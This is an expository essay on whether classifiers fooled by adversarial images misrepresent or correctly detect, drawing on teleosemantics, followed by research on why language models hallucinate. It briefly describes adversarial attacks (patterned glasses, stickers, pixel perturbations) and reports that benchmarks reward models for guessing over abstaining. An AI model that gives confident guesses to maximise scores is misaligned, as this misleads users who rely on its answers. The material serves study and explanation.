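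People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals. To test whether this was just because the alterations made the pictures less clear, the researchers also added the same patterns upside down. The upside-down patterns caused fewer mistakes, even though they disturbed the pictures by the same amount. In another condition, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong, and they tended to choose the one that the alteration targeted.

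So the patterns had some effect that depended on their form. But the changes were much larger than one step per pixel value, and the experiment tested only hurried choices between two options. It also doesn't show that people and networks responded to the same part of a pattern. An alteration that fools many classifiers may include faint edges or textures that a person could recognise as belonging to the other animal.

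Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given each picture, with as much time as they liked. Many of the pictures were *fooling images* rather than altered photographs. These are abstract patterns, or something like television static, to which a network confidently gives a label such as "baseball". Across eight experiments, participants picked the network's label more often than chance, even for pictures that earlier researchers had called unrecognisable.

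A participant can guess the label a machine would give a picture without seeing that object in it. Someone who notices curved red lines on a pale background may pick "baseball" because the other option is "bagel", even if they don't think the picture looks much like either.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (*eLife*, 2020), Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers raised further doubts by reanalysing Zhou and Firestone's data and running five new experiments. The original study had emphasised how many participants did better than chance, but this number can be high even if each participant beats chance only slightly. When participants chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the machine only about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing.

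Agreement also depended on which pictures and alternative labels the experimenters chose. It was weaker when the alternative labels were plausible descriptions of the picture, and Dujmović and colleagues found no agreement for images generated by some well-known methods. People can sometimes guess a network's label when the picture keeps a visible trace of the category, such as the stitching on a ball. Neither study gives any reason to think that a person could see the pattern the classifier responds to in the altered Labrador, where each pixel value has changed by at most one step.

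## Whether an adversarial example is misrepresented or correctly detected

The faint pattern that makes the classifier label the altered Labrador "goose" instead of "dog" may also occur in ordinary photographs of geese. If so, the classifier has either mistaken a dog for a goose or correctly detected a goose-like pattern that people cannot see, depending on what its "goose" state represents. The possible answers are easier to compare in a much smaller network that responds to only two features.

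### A network with two cues

Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats using two measurements of each photograph. The shape measurement, s, is +1 for the outline of a dog and −1 for the outline of a cat. The texture measurement, t, is +2 for the fine texture of a dog's coat and −2 for that of a cat's. In every training picture, both measurements agree with the label. The network computes

score = a·s + b·t

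and answers "dog" if the score is positive. The probability it gives to "dog" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

The loss on every training picture is then ln(1 + e^(−(a + 2b))), which depends only on a + 2b. A network that uses shape alone (a = 5, b = 0) does as well as one that uses texture alone (a = 0, b = 2.5). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent increases both, but it increases b twice as fast as a because the texture measurements are twice as large. Suppose training stops at a = 1 and b = 2. Every dog in the training set then has a score of 1 + 4 = 5, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 99.3 percent.

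Now someone edits a photograph of a cat. She keeps the outline but gives the fur a dog-like texture too fine for people to notice. The score is −1 + 4 = 3, so the network answers "dog" with 95 percent probability. The texture stands in for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

| What the "dog" state represents | Verdict on the edited cat |
|---|---|
| A dog | False |
| A dog-like texture in the picture | True |
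| A dog-like shape | False |
| A dog-like shape or a dog-like texture | True |
| A dog-like shape together with a dog-like texture | False |
| A positive score, whatever produces it | True |

In the training pictures, these contents were always true together or false together. The last one, *positive score*, is determinate and describes exactly what the network computes, but an intact network could never be wrong about it, so the disjunction problem returns. The content *dog* leaves room for error but seems to go beyond what the training required. These two contents illustrate Buckner's argument in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories which look to the past for content have trouble making it determinate while leaving room for error.

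Fodor raised this difficulty for frogs whose surroundings contain no small, dark, moving things except flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that selection favours a trait for a property only if the property helped to cause the selection. This reply rules out some contents. If every dog in the training set wore a collar, but the network received no measurement of collars, collars did nothing to lower the loss. But shape and texture both lowered it, contributing 1 and 4 to the score of 5. Dogs also helped to lower it, by causing both the measurements and the labels.

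The engineers could separate the cues by adding edited cats to the training set under the label "cat". The network would then have to make −a + 2b negative, so it would rely mainly on shape. But retraining would give the network a new history and new weights, and would not settle what the original "dog" state represented.

### The bar magnet and the red flag

Dretske's bacteria also rely on a cue that someone can fake. The magnetic field corresponds to the texture, the oxygen-free sediment to the dog, and the person with the bar magnet to the person who edits the photograph. Dretske thought that the bacteria's history was compatible with both verdicts, misrepresentation and correct detection.

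Millikan replied in 1991 that the mechanisms that use the magnet's pull would work just as well if the pull were toward the North Star, as long as there was less oxygen in that direction. On her view, the pull represents the direction of less oxygen, and the bar magnet makes that representation false. Extending this reply to the two-cue network would require finding a user of its answers who needs dogs and for whom the texture is only a means of finding them.

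The case of Pietroski's kimu favours the opposite verdict. Red things trigger the brain state that keeps the kimu away from the snorf, so a red flag in a crowd of snorf would trigger that state much as a dog's texture on a cat triggers the network's answer "dog". Pietroski thought that the kimu's eagerness to approach the flag would confirm that they represent red. An engineer could likewise edit many photographs and confirm that texture controls the network's answer. Millikan can accept both results as evidence of what triggers a state, but not of what the state represents.

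Carolyn Price defends Millikan's interpretation by arguing that contents should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that wanting to see red is reason enough. It adds that, on Price's interpretation, the only explanation for the kimu's eagerness to join snorf near a red flag is that the kimu cannot represent those snorf correctly.

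The two contents may serve different explanations. An engineer would mention the texture to explain why the network answered "dog" for the edited cat, but she would mention dogs to explain why anyone finds the network useful. Neander's appeal to the science of vision favours the first sort of explanation.

The network differs from the kimu because dogs cause dog-like textures in photographs, whereas redness in Pietroski's story neither causes the absence of snorfs nor results from it. A network that responds to the texture may therefore also be responding to dogs.

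### What the producer responds to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Neander's theory applies to such causal chains. If selection favoured a response to two links, the state represents the further link when responding to the nearer one was a means of responding to the further one, and not the other way round.

In the two-cue network, one chain runs from the dog to its coat, then to the texture in the picture file, and then to the "dog" state. If training favoured a response to the file as a means of responding to coats, the state represents something about the animal's coat. It is then false of the cat in the edited picture, because the animal in front of the camera had a cat's coat.

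So the defender of correct detection has to show both that the network represents texture and that this texture is a pattern in the picture file. The same is true of the altered Labrador. Nothing on that lawn had a goose-like pattern, so the "goose" state is false if it represents anything about the scene, whether a goose or only the texture of feathers.

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson distinguishes the distality problem from what he calls the vertical problem. The distality problem is which object a state represents, such as a worm or the worm's image on a toad's retina. The vertical problem is which property the state attributes to that object, such as being long and thin, being edible or being a worm. Debates about whether a classifier detects textures or animals are usually about properties. But whether the classifier is right about a digitally altered photograph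 depends first on whether it represents the file or the scene.

Neander's rule about means may imply that the state represents a dog rather than a dog's coat. Schulte imagined insects that turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and catch only the red insects. The toads respond to potassium by responding to red, so on Neander's theory their state would seem to represent potassium, although she wanted perceptual states to represent surface properties. Similarly, an animal has a dog's coat partly because it is a dog. Schulte would choose the surface property because it is the more immediate cause. For the edited cat, the state is false whether it represents a dog or a dog's coat.

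The verdict changes if the shorter explanation of training is right, and all that matters is that certain pixel patterns accompanied certain labels. Training then favoured the response to the pixels, but not as a means of responding to anything else, so the "dog" state is true of the edited cat picture.

### What the consumer needs

On Millikan's theory, identical networks can represent different things if they have different consumers. Suppose a firm connects the two-cue network to the camera of a pet door and, over many rounds of testing, keeps the versions that let dogs in and keep cats out. Opening the door serves its purpose only when a dog is outside, so the "dog" state represents a dog. If a neighbour feeds the edited photograph into the system, the state is false and the door opens when no dog is there.

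Another firm uses the network to search a picture archive for textile designers and keeps the versions that find the coat textures its customers want. By coincidence, the network it ends up with has the same weights. The designers are happy with the picture of the edited cat because it has the texture they asked for. So in the archive, the "dog" state represents a texture and is true of the picture.

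Millikan requires selection or learning to have fitted the producer and consumer to each other, so connecting a finished network to a door would not be enough. Contents would still vary with what the output is for, which may seem odd to someone who wants them to explain how the network processes pictures, but natural to someone who wants them to explain why the door opens for the right animals.

A network that has only been used in the laboratory has no such door or archive. Its nearest thing to a consumer is the formula that compares its answers with labels. People would label the edited photograph "cat", so even a state that represented only *picture that people label "dog"* would be false. The state is therefore false whether the network's task is to name animals or to match labels. The choice of task would matter if workers had consistently labelled wolves "dog", because the answer "dog"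 would then match the label but misname the animal.

Manolo Martínez proposes that a state represents the natural kind that explains why the relevant properties so often occur together, so the frog's state represents flies. Shape and texture go together in the training pictures because dogs have both, so on his proposal the "dog" state represents dogs and is false of the edited cat. Karl Bergman, by contrast, accepts that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate and compares this to vagueness. On that view, classifying the edited cat as a dog might be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, which would help explain why philosophers disagree about such cases.

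### Several routes to one dog

Dretske thought that a creature with only one way of detecting something cannot clearly misrepresent it. But if two different stimuli can each produce the same inner state, the state seems to represent neither stimulus, because it is equally related to both. The remaining candidate for what it represents is the object that causes both stimuli.

The two-cue network has two routes of this kind. If blur removes the texture from a photograph, so that t = 0, a dog's shape alone gives a score of 1 and a probability of 73 percent for "dog". If a bush hides the outline, so that s = 0, the texture alone gives a score of 4 and a probability of 98 percent. But the content could still be *dog-like shape or dog-like texture*, in which case the answer for the edited cat is correct. Dretske saw this problem and appealed to learning to solve it.

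Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can also learn to recognise them by smell. Loewer objects that the list of stimuli is fixed once the rat dies. Garson replies that the detecting mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli the rat learns to use, not to a particular list, so the content is never a list, even for one animal at one time.

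During training, a network resembles the rat, because the training program will use any pattern in the pictures that helps predict the label. Fixing the weights at release corresponds to the death in Loewer's objection. Garson's reply might still save the distal content, but the rat's learning mechanism is part of the rat, while the training program is not part of the network. The reply therefore requires networks to get their functions from the programs that train them, as in Conley's proposal for synapses and pruning.

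A further difficulty is that the rat's routes all lead back to snakes, but a network's routes have both dogs and the label "dog" in common, because every pattern it learns has to predict that label. Learning more patterns will not separate the two as long as the labels are right. However, the network misrepresents the edited cat whether it represents dogs or the label, so Dretske's proposal does support the view that a network with many learned routes has made a mistake.

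Schulte solves the distality problem with *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perception stable while the stimulus changes. A tennis ball looks about the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on the retina grows. No single retinal image is the normal cause of the perception, and a list of them would be highly disjunctive. Schulte therefore takes the content to be the least disjunctive normal cause, which is the size of the ball. Garson objects that preferring less disjunctive contents is ad hoc and that constancy is just a special case of Dretske's several routes. Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that the Dretskean alternative has an empirical problem and a problem with response functions that change.

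Researchers could apply Schulte's idea by photographing the same dog's coat from several distances and in different light, and recording which units in a classifier respond. As the camera moves away, the hairs cover fewer pixels, so the pattern in the file changes while the coat stays the same. If a unit kept responding despite these changes, that would be some reason to think it represents the coat. A unit that responded only to one fixed arrangement of pixels would be a better candidate for proximal content, and it might well respond correctly to an edited file.

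### Different contents in different layers

Perhaps both descriptions of the edited cat image are correct, but of different parts of the network. An early unit correctly detects a texture, and the output state then misrepresents the animal. Scientists commonly describe human vision in a similar way, saying that the brain represents surface features before deeper properties. This would also explain why each side finds its own verdict obvious, since engineers who study individual units see patterns that are really there, while users see a cat labeled "dog".

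This answer holds only if the pattern is in the file and the early unit has the function of responding to it. Some adversarial examples may not meet both conditions. If features share units, as in the interference account, many small overlaps can make a layer register a goose-like feature that the picture lacks. The early state is then false too, and the error carries through to the output state.

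The early unit's function must also be only to respond to the texture. Neander's notion of a most specific function supports this, because responding to the texture is the unit's own contribution, and later layers do the remaining processing. Millikan's theory supports it less well, because the consumers of an early unit are the later layers, and in the two-cue network they use the texture only to tell dogs from cats. They succeeded in the past because the texture occurred with dogs, so the early state may represent a dog as well, and would then also be false of the edited cat.

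A larger network could avoid this result by using the same unit for several purposes. Suppose a texture unit helps the network to recognise dogs, wolves and fur rugs. The texture, unlike the presence of a dog, can explain all of those successes. So on Millikan's theory, an early unit with many uses more plausibly represents a texture than one with a single use does. Researchers could look for such uses by tracing which later units depend on the early unit.

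The output state needs a function beyond adding up cues. If its only function is to register a positive score, then both layers are right about the edited cat and the network has made no mistake. To show that the output is wrong, a defender of the layered answer must appeal either to the longer explanation of training, in which dogs matter, or to a consumer of the output, such as the pet door.

It may also be hard to establish what a unit represents. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, approach this through *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have changed a computer's decision. For example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. A program finds such an explanation by solving the problem

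minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y.

Here x is the original input, y is the network f's answer to it, and d measures the distance from x to the new input x′. Attackers solve the same problem to make adversarial examples. Browne and Swift argue that a change in income explains a decision and a change in pixel values does not, because people understand incomes, while a single pixel value means almost nothing to them. They conclude that explaining a network's decisions requires interpreting its hidden layers.

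They suggest that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with what English speakers call whiskers. For a teleosemanticist, this correlation is only evidence of the unit's function, because the unit might respond to whiskers as a by-product of responding to something else. To support a claim about function, researchers could save copies of the network during training, switch the unit off in each, and measure whether the loss rises on pictures with whiskers.

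### Lens flares and overshoots

Most of the debate about non-robust features has treated them either as noise or as a signal from the things in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, proposes a third possibility, that they are *artefacts*, which can help with prediction but come from an interaction between the data and the way a system processes them. A lens flare in a photograph, for instance, carries information about the position and brightness of a light, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light.

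Buckner gives an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, he cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to +1, the sum of the first n waves is

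S(x) = (4/π) [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)],

where x is the distance from the jump. The sum rises too high just after the jump, with its peak at x = π/(2n). With 5 waves, the peak is about 1.18 at a distance of 0.31. With 125 waves, it is still about 1.18 but at a distance of only 0.013. Adding waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot is therefore a good guide to where the signal jumps and a bad guide to its value there.

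Buckner thinks that the late layers of a deep network may produce similar artefacts. Early image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns, which came from the step length of one of their operations and statistical properties of the data. The patterns contained some information about the edges of objects. Engineers could reduce or remove the patterns once they had found the cause.

Buckner warns against treating a feature as an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, and their plumage has contrasts that are invisible to most people but may matter in courtship. Whether a feature counts as an artefact also depends partly on people's purposes. J. J. Abrams wanted lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so Buckner does not count them as artefacts. A teleosemantic theory cannot let content depend on what people want in this way, but it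 can use the causal part of the idea, which is about where a pattern comes from.

If the pattern behind an adversarial example is an artefact of the network's own processing, it is less plausible that the network has correctly detected something. The picture file contains something that triggers the pattern, as the forest contained flickering light, but the pattern itself arises in the network. The answer still need not be an error, because training can favour a response to an artefact that helps to lower the loss. Suppose a program learns to find jumps in signals by looking for overshoots. When it finds one, its state could represent a jump and usually be true. If someone added a fake overshoot to a smooth signal, the state would be false, for the same reason as with the bacteria and the bar magnet. So even if researchers showed that a feature was an artefact, they would still have to work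 out what the network's response to it represents.

### How to recognise an artefact

To investigate whether a feature is an artefact, Buckner recommends that researchers classify non-robust features and find out which choices in a network's design produce each type, as they did with the checkerboards. He begins with Goh's distinction between ensembles and containments. An ensemble of many weak features might be worth keeping, like a texture that people don't recognise. A containment is dispensable, since the robust feature inside it predicts the label without the fragile part.

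Researchers can also use *triangulation*, a method from sociology that examines the same question in the data in several ways. A feature that appears under many methods is less likely to be an artefact of any of them. The evidence on non-robust features is mixed by this standard. Adversarial examples often fool networks of different designs, but Li and colleagues found non-robust features much less useful to networks that learned without labels. Buckner adds that researchers cannot be sure what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features. Several designs may share the operation that causes the artefact.

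The remaining test is intervention. Migraine medicine would remove the aura without changing the forest. But if a network that predicts how proteins fold relied on an obscure pattern, and chemists could use that pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Buckner allows that this requirement may be too strict for some sciences.

Editing a photograph is a poor way to test whether a pattern in it is an artefact. Editing the texture in a picture of a dog does not change the dog, but neither does editing its shape, which is not an artefact. It would be better to change the possible causes of the pattern one at a time. If the pattern disappears when a groomer clips the dog, it probably comes from the coat. If it disappears when the photographer changes the lens, it probably comes from the camera. If only a change in the network's design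 removes it, it is probably an artefact of the network.

### Altered photographs and nonsense images

Buckner also argues that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial example depicts. He compares adversarial examples to the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. If an image of the dress is generated artificially, there may be no fact about the dress's real colour. He thinks adversarial examples are similar because they are usually generated artificially, and only to make people and networks give different answers. There is then little to show which answer is right.

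This is more convincing for some images than for others. The altered Labrador is a photograph of a dog that stood on a lawn. Moving each pixel value by one step changes the file less than ordinary compression often does, and a compressed picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. The same goes for the edited cat. Enough editing would make it unclear what a photograph was of, but that gives no reason for doubt when almost all of the original remains.

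Buckner distinguishes such altered photographs from what engineers call "rubbish" images, in which a program generates a nonsense picture or adds a meaningless patch to an ordinary one. The patches can be physical objects, such as stickers that can make a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign. A pair of glasses with a printed pattern made a face-recognition network identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time. The man was plainly not Jovovich, but the pattern on his glasses, unlike the pattern on the Labrador, really was in front of the camera.

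The table compares three cases in which the attack uses a pattern that helps predict the false label in ordinary photographs. If the attack instead exploits a quirk of one network, even the content about the file may be false.

| Image and answer | If the state represents a pattern in the file | If it represents a pattern on something photographed | If it represents what or who was photographed |
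|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Labrador, "goose" | True | False | False |
| Man in printed glasses, "Milla Jovovich" | True | True | False |
| Computer-generated static, "baseball" | True | False | False |

The static isn't a picture of anything, so Buckner is right that nothing determines what it depicts. But the network's state may still be false. On Millikan's theory, a frog's signal is false if nothing edible is there. Likewise, the network's "baseball" state is false if its content is that the camera photographed a baseball. The classifier may have had no true answer available, because an engineer limited its labels to a fixed list of objects. In that case, the fault lies with whoever used it on static, or with a design that has no label for "none of these".

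"Baseball" could be true of the static if it meant only that the picture looks like a baseball. According to Buckner, Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks model how things look to people but lack the resources to distinguish this from what things are. Ordinary training does little to teach a network the distinction, because almost every picture labelled "baseball" both looks like a baseball and shows one. The two contents occur together in training, like the shape and texture of the dogs. Engineers could separate them by adding pictures of painted oranges, wax fruit and stuffed animals, labelled with what the objects really are.

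## How language models come to hallucinate

In training pictures, what looks like a baseball usually is one. Similarly, the likely continuation of a text is usually true. For example, the most likely next word after "The capital of France is" is "Paris". But pre-training rewards a language model only for predicting what comes next, so when the likely continuation is false, the model can produce a false statement.

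### Four causes of one wrong date

The language model may have given the wrong date of birth for the botanist, "14 March 1832", because the right date was absent from the training text, or so rare that training left no usable trace of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a real case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

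The training text may also contain the wrong date, perhaps because several websites copied it from one faulty encyclopedia. A falsehood can even appear more often than the truth. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical paper on hallucination, cites evidence that in large collections of text, the myth that people use 10 percent of their brains is more common than its correction. If 70 percent of the relevant passages repeat a myth, a model minimises its loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.7.

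Third, a model may have the right information but not use it in its answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". The model receives this word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. V3 probably had information about the spelling too, since the two models presumably learned from similar text.

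Finally, the answer may conflict with a document in the prompt. If the user pastes in an obituary that gives the botanist's date of birth, the model might still output a different one. Or the obituary might not mention the date, and the model might supply one as if it came from the obituary. Engineers call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the prompt and *extrinsic* if it contradicts the training data or the outside world.

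These causes can combine, as when a false date from the training text overrides the true one in the obituary. A reader cannot tell from the words "14 March 1832" which cause was at work, but whether a function has gone unperformed may depend on it.

### From judging to generating

Kalai and colleagues' main proof concerns errors that pre-training would produce even if every sentence in the training text were true. It shows that a model that generates text can also be used to judge whether a text is valid, and that a model that does this poorly must also generate text poorly.

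The proof excludes nonsense and divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The model assigns each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the texts in E.

Next comes an artificial test called *Is-It-Valid*. Half of its items come from the training distribution and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, picked at random so that each is equally likely. To use the language model as a judge, the researchers count a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items the model misjudges, then

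err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 is simple to explain when the model classifies an error as valid. The test includes any given error with probability 1/(2|E|), so misclassifying it adds that much to err_iiv. But the model misclassifies an error only if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model may also misclassify a valid text as an error because it gives that text a low probability. Suppose low-probability texts make up 30 percent of the training distribution. If the model is *calibrated*, they also make up 30 percent of its output. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for only a little of that 30 percent and the rest must be errors.

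The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training texts that score above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Pre-training tends to make δ small. If high-scoring texts made up 70 percent of the training distribution but only 60 percent of the model's output, scaling up their probabilities would lower the loss, so gradient descent would not yet have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before further training.

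The bound can be very tight, as in the example of the botanist. Ignoring the year, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. No date scores above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

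A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated, because the training text usually gives an answer. So the theorem applies to models that predict text well, and it doesn't rule out other models that make no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. *Language Without Propositions* describes a different proof that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But that proof allows only one correct output for each input, so abstaining seems to count as a failure.

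### Facts that occur only once

An idea of Alan Turing's lets us estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text. Suppose a naturalist records 100 birds at random in a forest, and 20 of them belong to species she has recorded only once. The chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is then about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday does not appear in the text. If birthdays follow no pattern, a model can only guess the birthdays of these people.

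This is why Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays in such a case. The number of birthdays that occur once is an estimate of how many others are missing from the training data, and the model need not be wrong about the ones that occur once.

The exact theorem contains some corrections. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. If every question has |E| possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 percent,

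err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a calibrated model with s = 0.2 and |E| = 364, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8 percent with a million training examples and 18 percent with 100 million. So "at least about 20 percent" is a good approximation for very large training sets. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to s, so this minimum could not be much higher.

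The proof assumes that the training statements are all true, that there is one way to state each fact, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that real conditions are mostly less favourable and should lead to more errors. The proof also assumes that the right answers are random and independent of one another. That is plausible for birthdays, but a model could often guess a botanist's nationality from her name, and would then do better than the bound suggests.

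Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work, published in *Nature*, report that later experiments largely support the relation between single occurrences, calibration and hallucination. They concede that it does not fit one familiar kind of hallucination, the invented references that models have often produced. Scholars publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears many times, on personal pages, in reference lists and elsewhere, and few titles should occur only once. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

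The underlying model may also be unable to use information in the prompt. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has to predict "her mind" or "his mind" from "out of" alone. If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

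According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier bound that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. The bound also has an error term that grows with the size of the training text, so for a large enough text it no longer guarantees any hallucination. Kalai and Vempala can avoid this only by making another assumption, about the probabilities of facts. The objection does not apply directly to the newer theorem, whose correction for N shrinks as N grows, but that theorem gets this result by assuming random facts.

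*Language Without Propositions* argues instead that language models hallucinate because they represent tokens rather than propositions, which are the things that can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate. This may partly explain errors about facts that the training text contains. It cannot explain the errors about birthdays missing from that text, because a model that represented propositions perfectly would still lack the date, and at best would be better able to abstain.

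### Why guessing pays

Developers could use fine-tuning to make a model output "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs L points. If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

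c − (1 − c) · L.

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever c is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows how the penalty affects a guess with a 50% chance of being right.

| Cost of an error | Expected score of a guess at 50% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 75% |
| 9 | −4 | 90% |

When wrong answers lose no points, even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" earns. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when its confidence is low.

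In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. They used four leading models of 2025 and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The rates below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
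|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But when the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including zero, where they used it to choose the better of the two answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

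Rewards during training also affect hallucination. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded models for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

These experiments show that scoring can favour guessing and that different rewards lead to less of it. It is plausible that developers have turned down more cautious models because of their test scores, but the experiments did not study companies' decisions, so they do not show how often this has happened.

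More accurate models still seem to guess a great deal. According to the blog Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions in its AA-Omniscience test correctly, the highest accuracy on that test at the time. The company also reported a hallucination rate of 86 percent for the model. This is presumably a share of the questions that the model did not get right, since the two figures add up to more than 100. If so, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of all the questions and abstained on about 6 percent. Rates from different tests are not comparable, because the same model will make more errors on harder questions.

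### Units that respond to familiar names

A model could avoid many wrong guesses if its internal state indicated that it lacked the relevant facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models from Google. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that represents a layer's state using a few units from a very large set. This helps to separate features that share units in the original network.

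The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They compared how often each unit of the autoencoder was active at the end of known and unknown names. Some units were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one unit responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

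To test whether these units affected the answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed the units' activity while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unit for unknown names, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights to stop the model from producing this signal, it declined much less often. Strengthening the unit for known names had a smaller effect, but it could make the model state false details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

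They also found part of the mechanism. In Gemma, *attention heads* later in the network copy facts about a person from the position of the name to where the answer begins. The unit for unknown names makes these heads give less weight to the name, so less information reaches the answer.

The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also strong, since the added signal was about twice the size of the layer's normal state. Still, random units added in the same way served as a control, and the units under study came from the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have reused a signal that pre-training had already produced.

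In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers asked it in a conversation which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no definite record of him. When they gave it only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball".

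In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default. Features for known names and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same features may help to explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and that substantially suppressing them led the model to decline for him too. The model had enough information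 to make his name familiar, but that did not mean it could name one of his papers. If this is right, the model would be more likely to invent the botanist's date of birth when her name was well known and only the date was missing.

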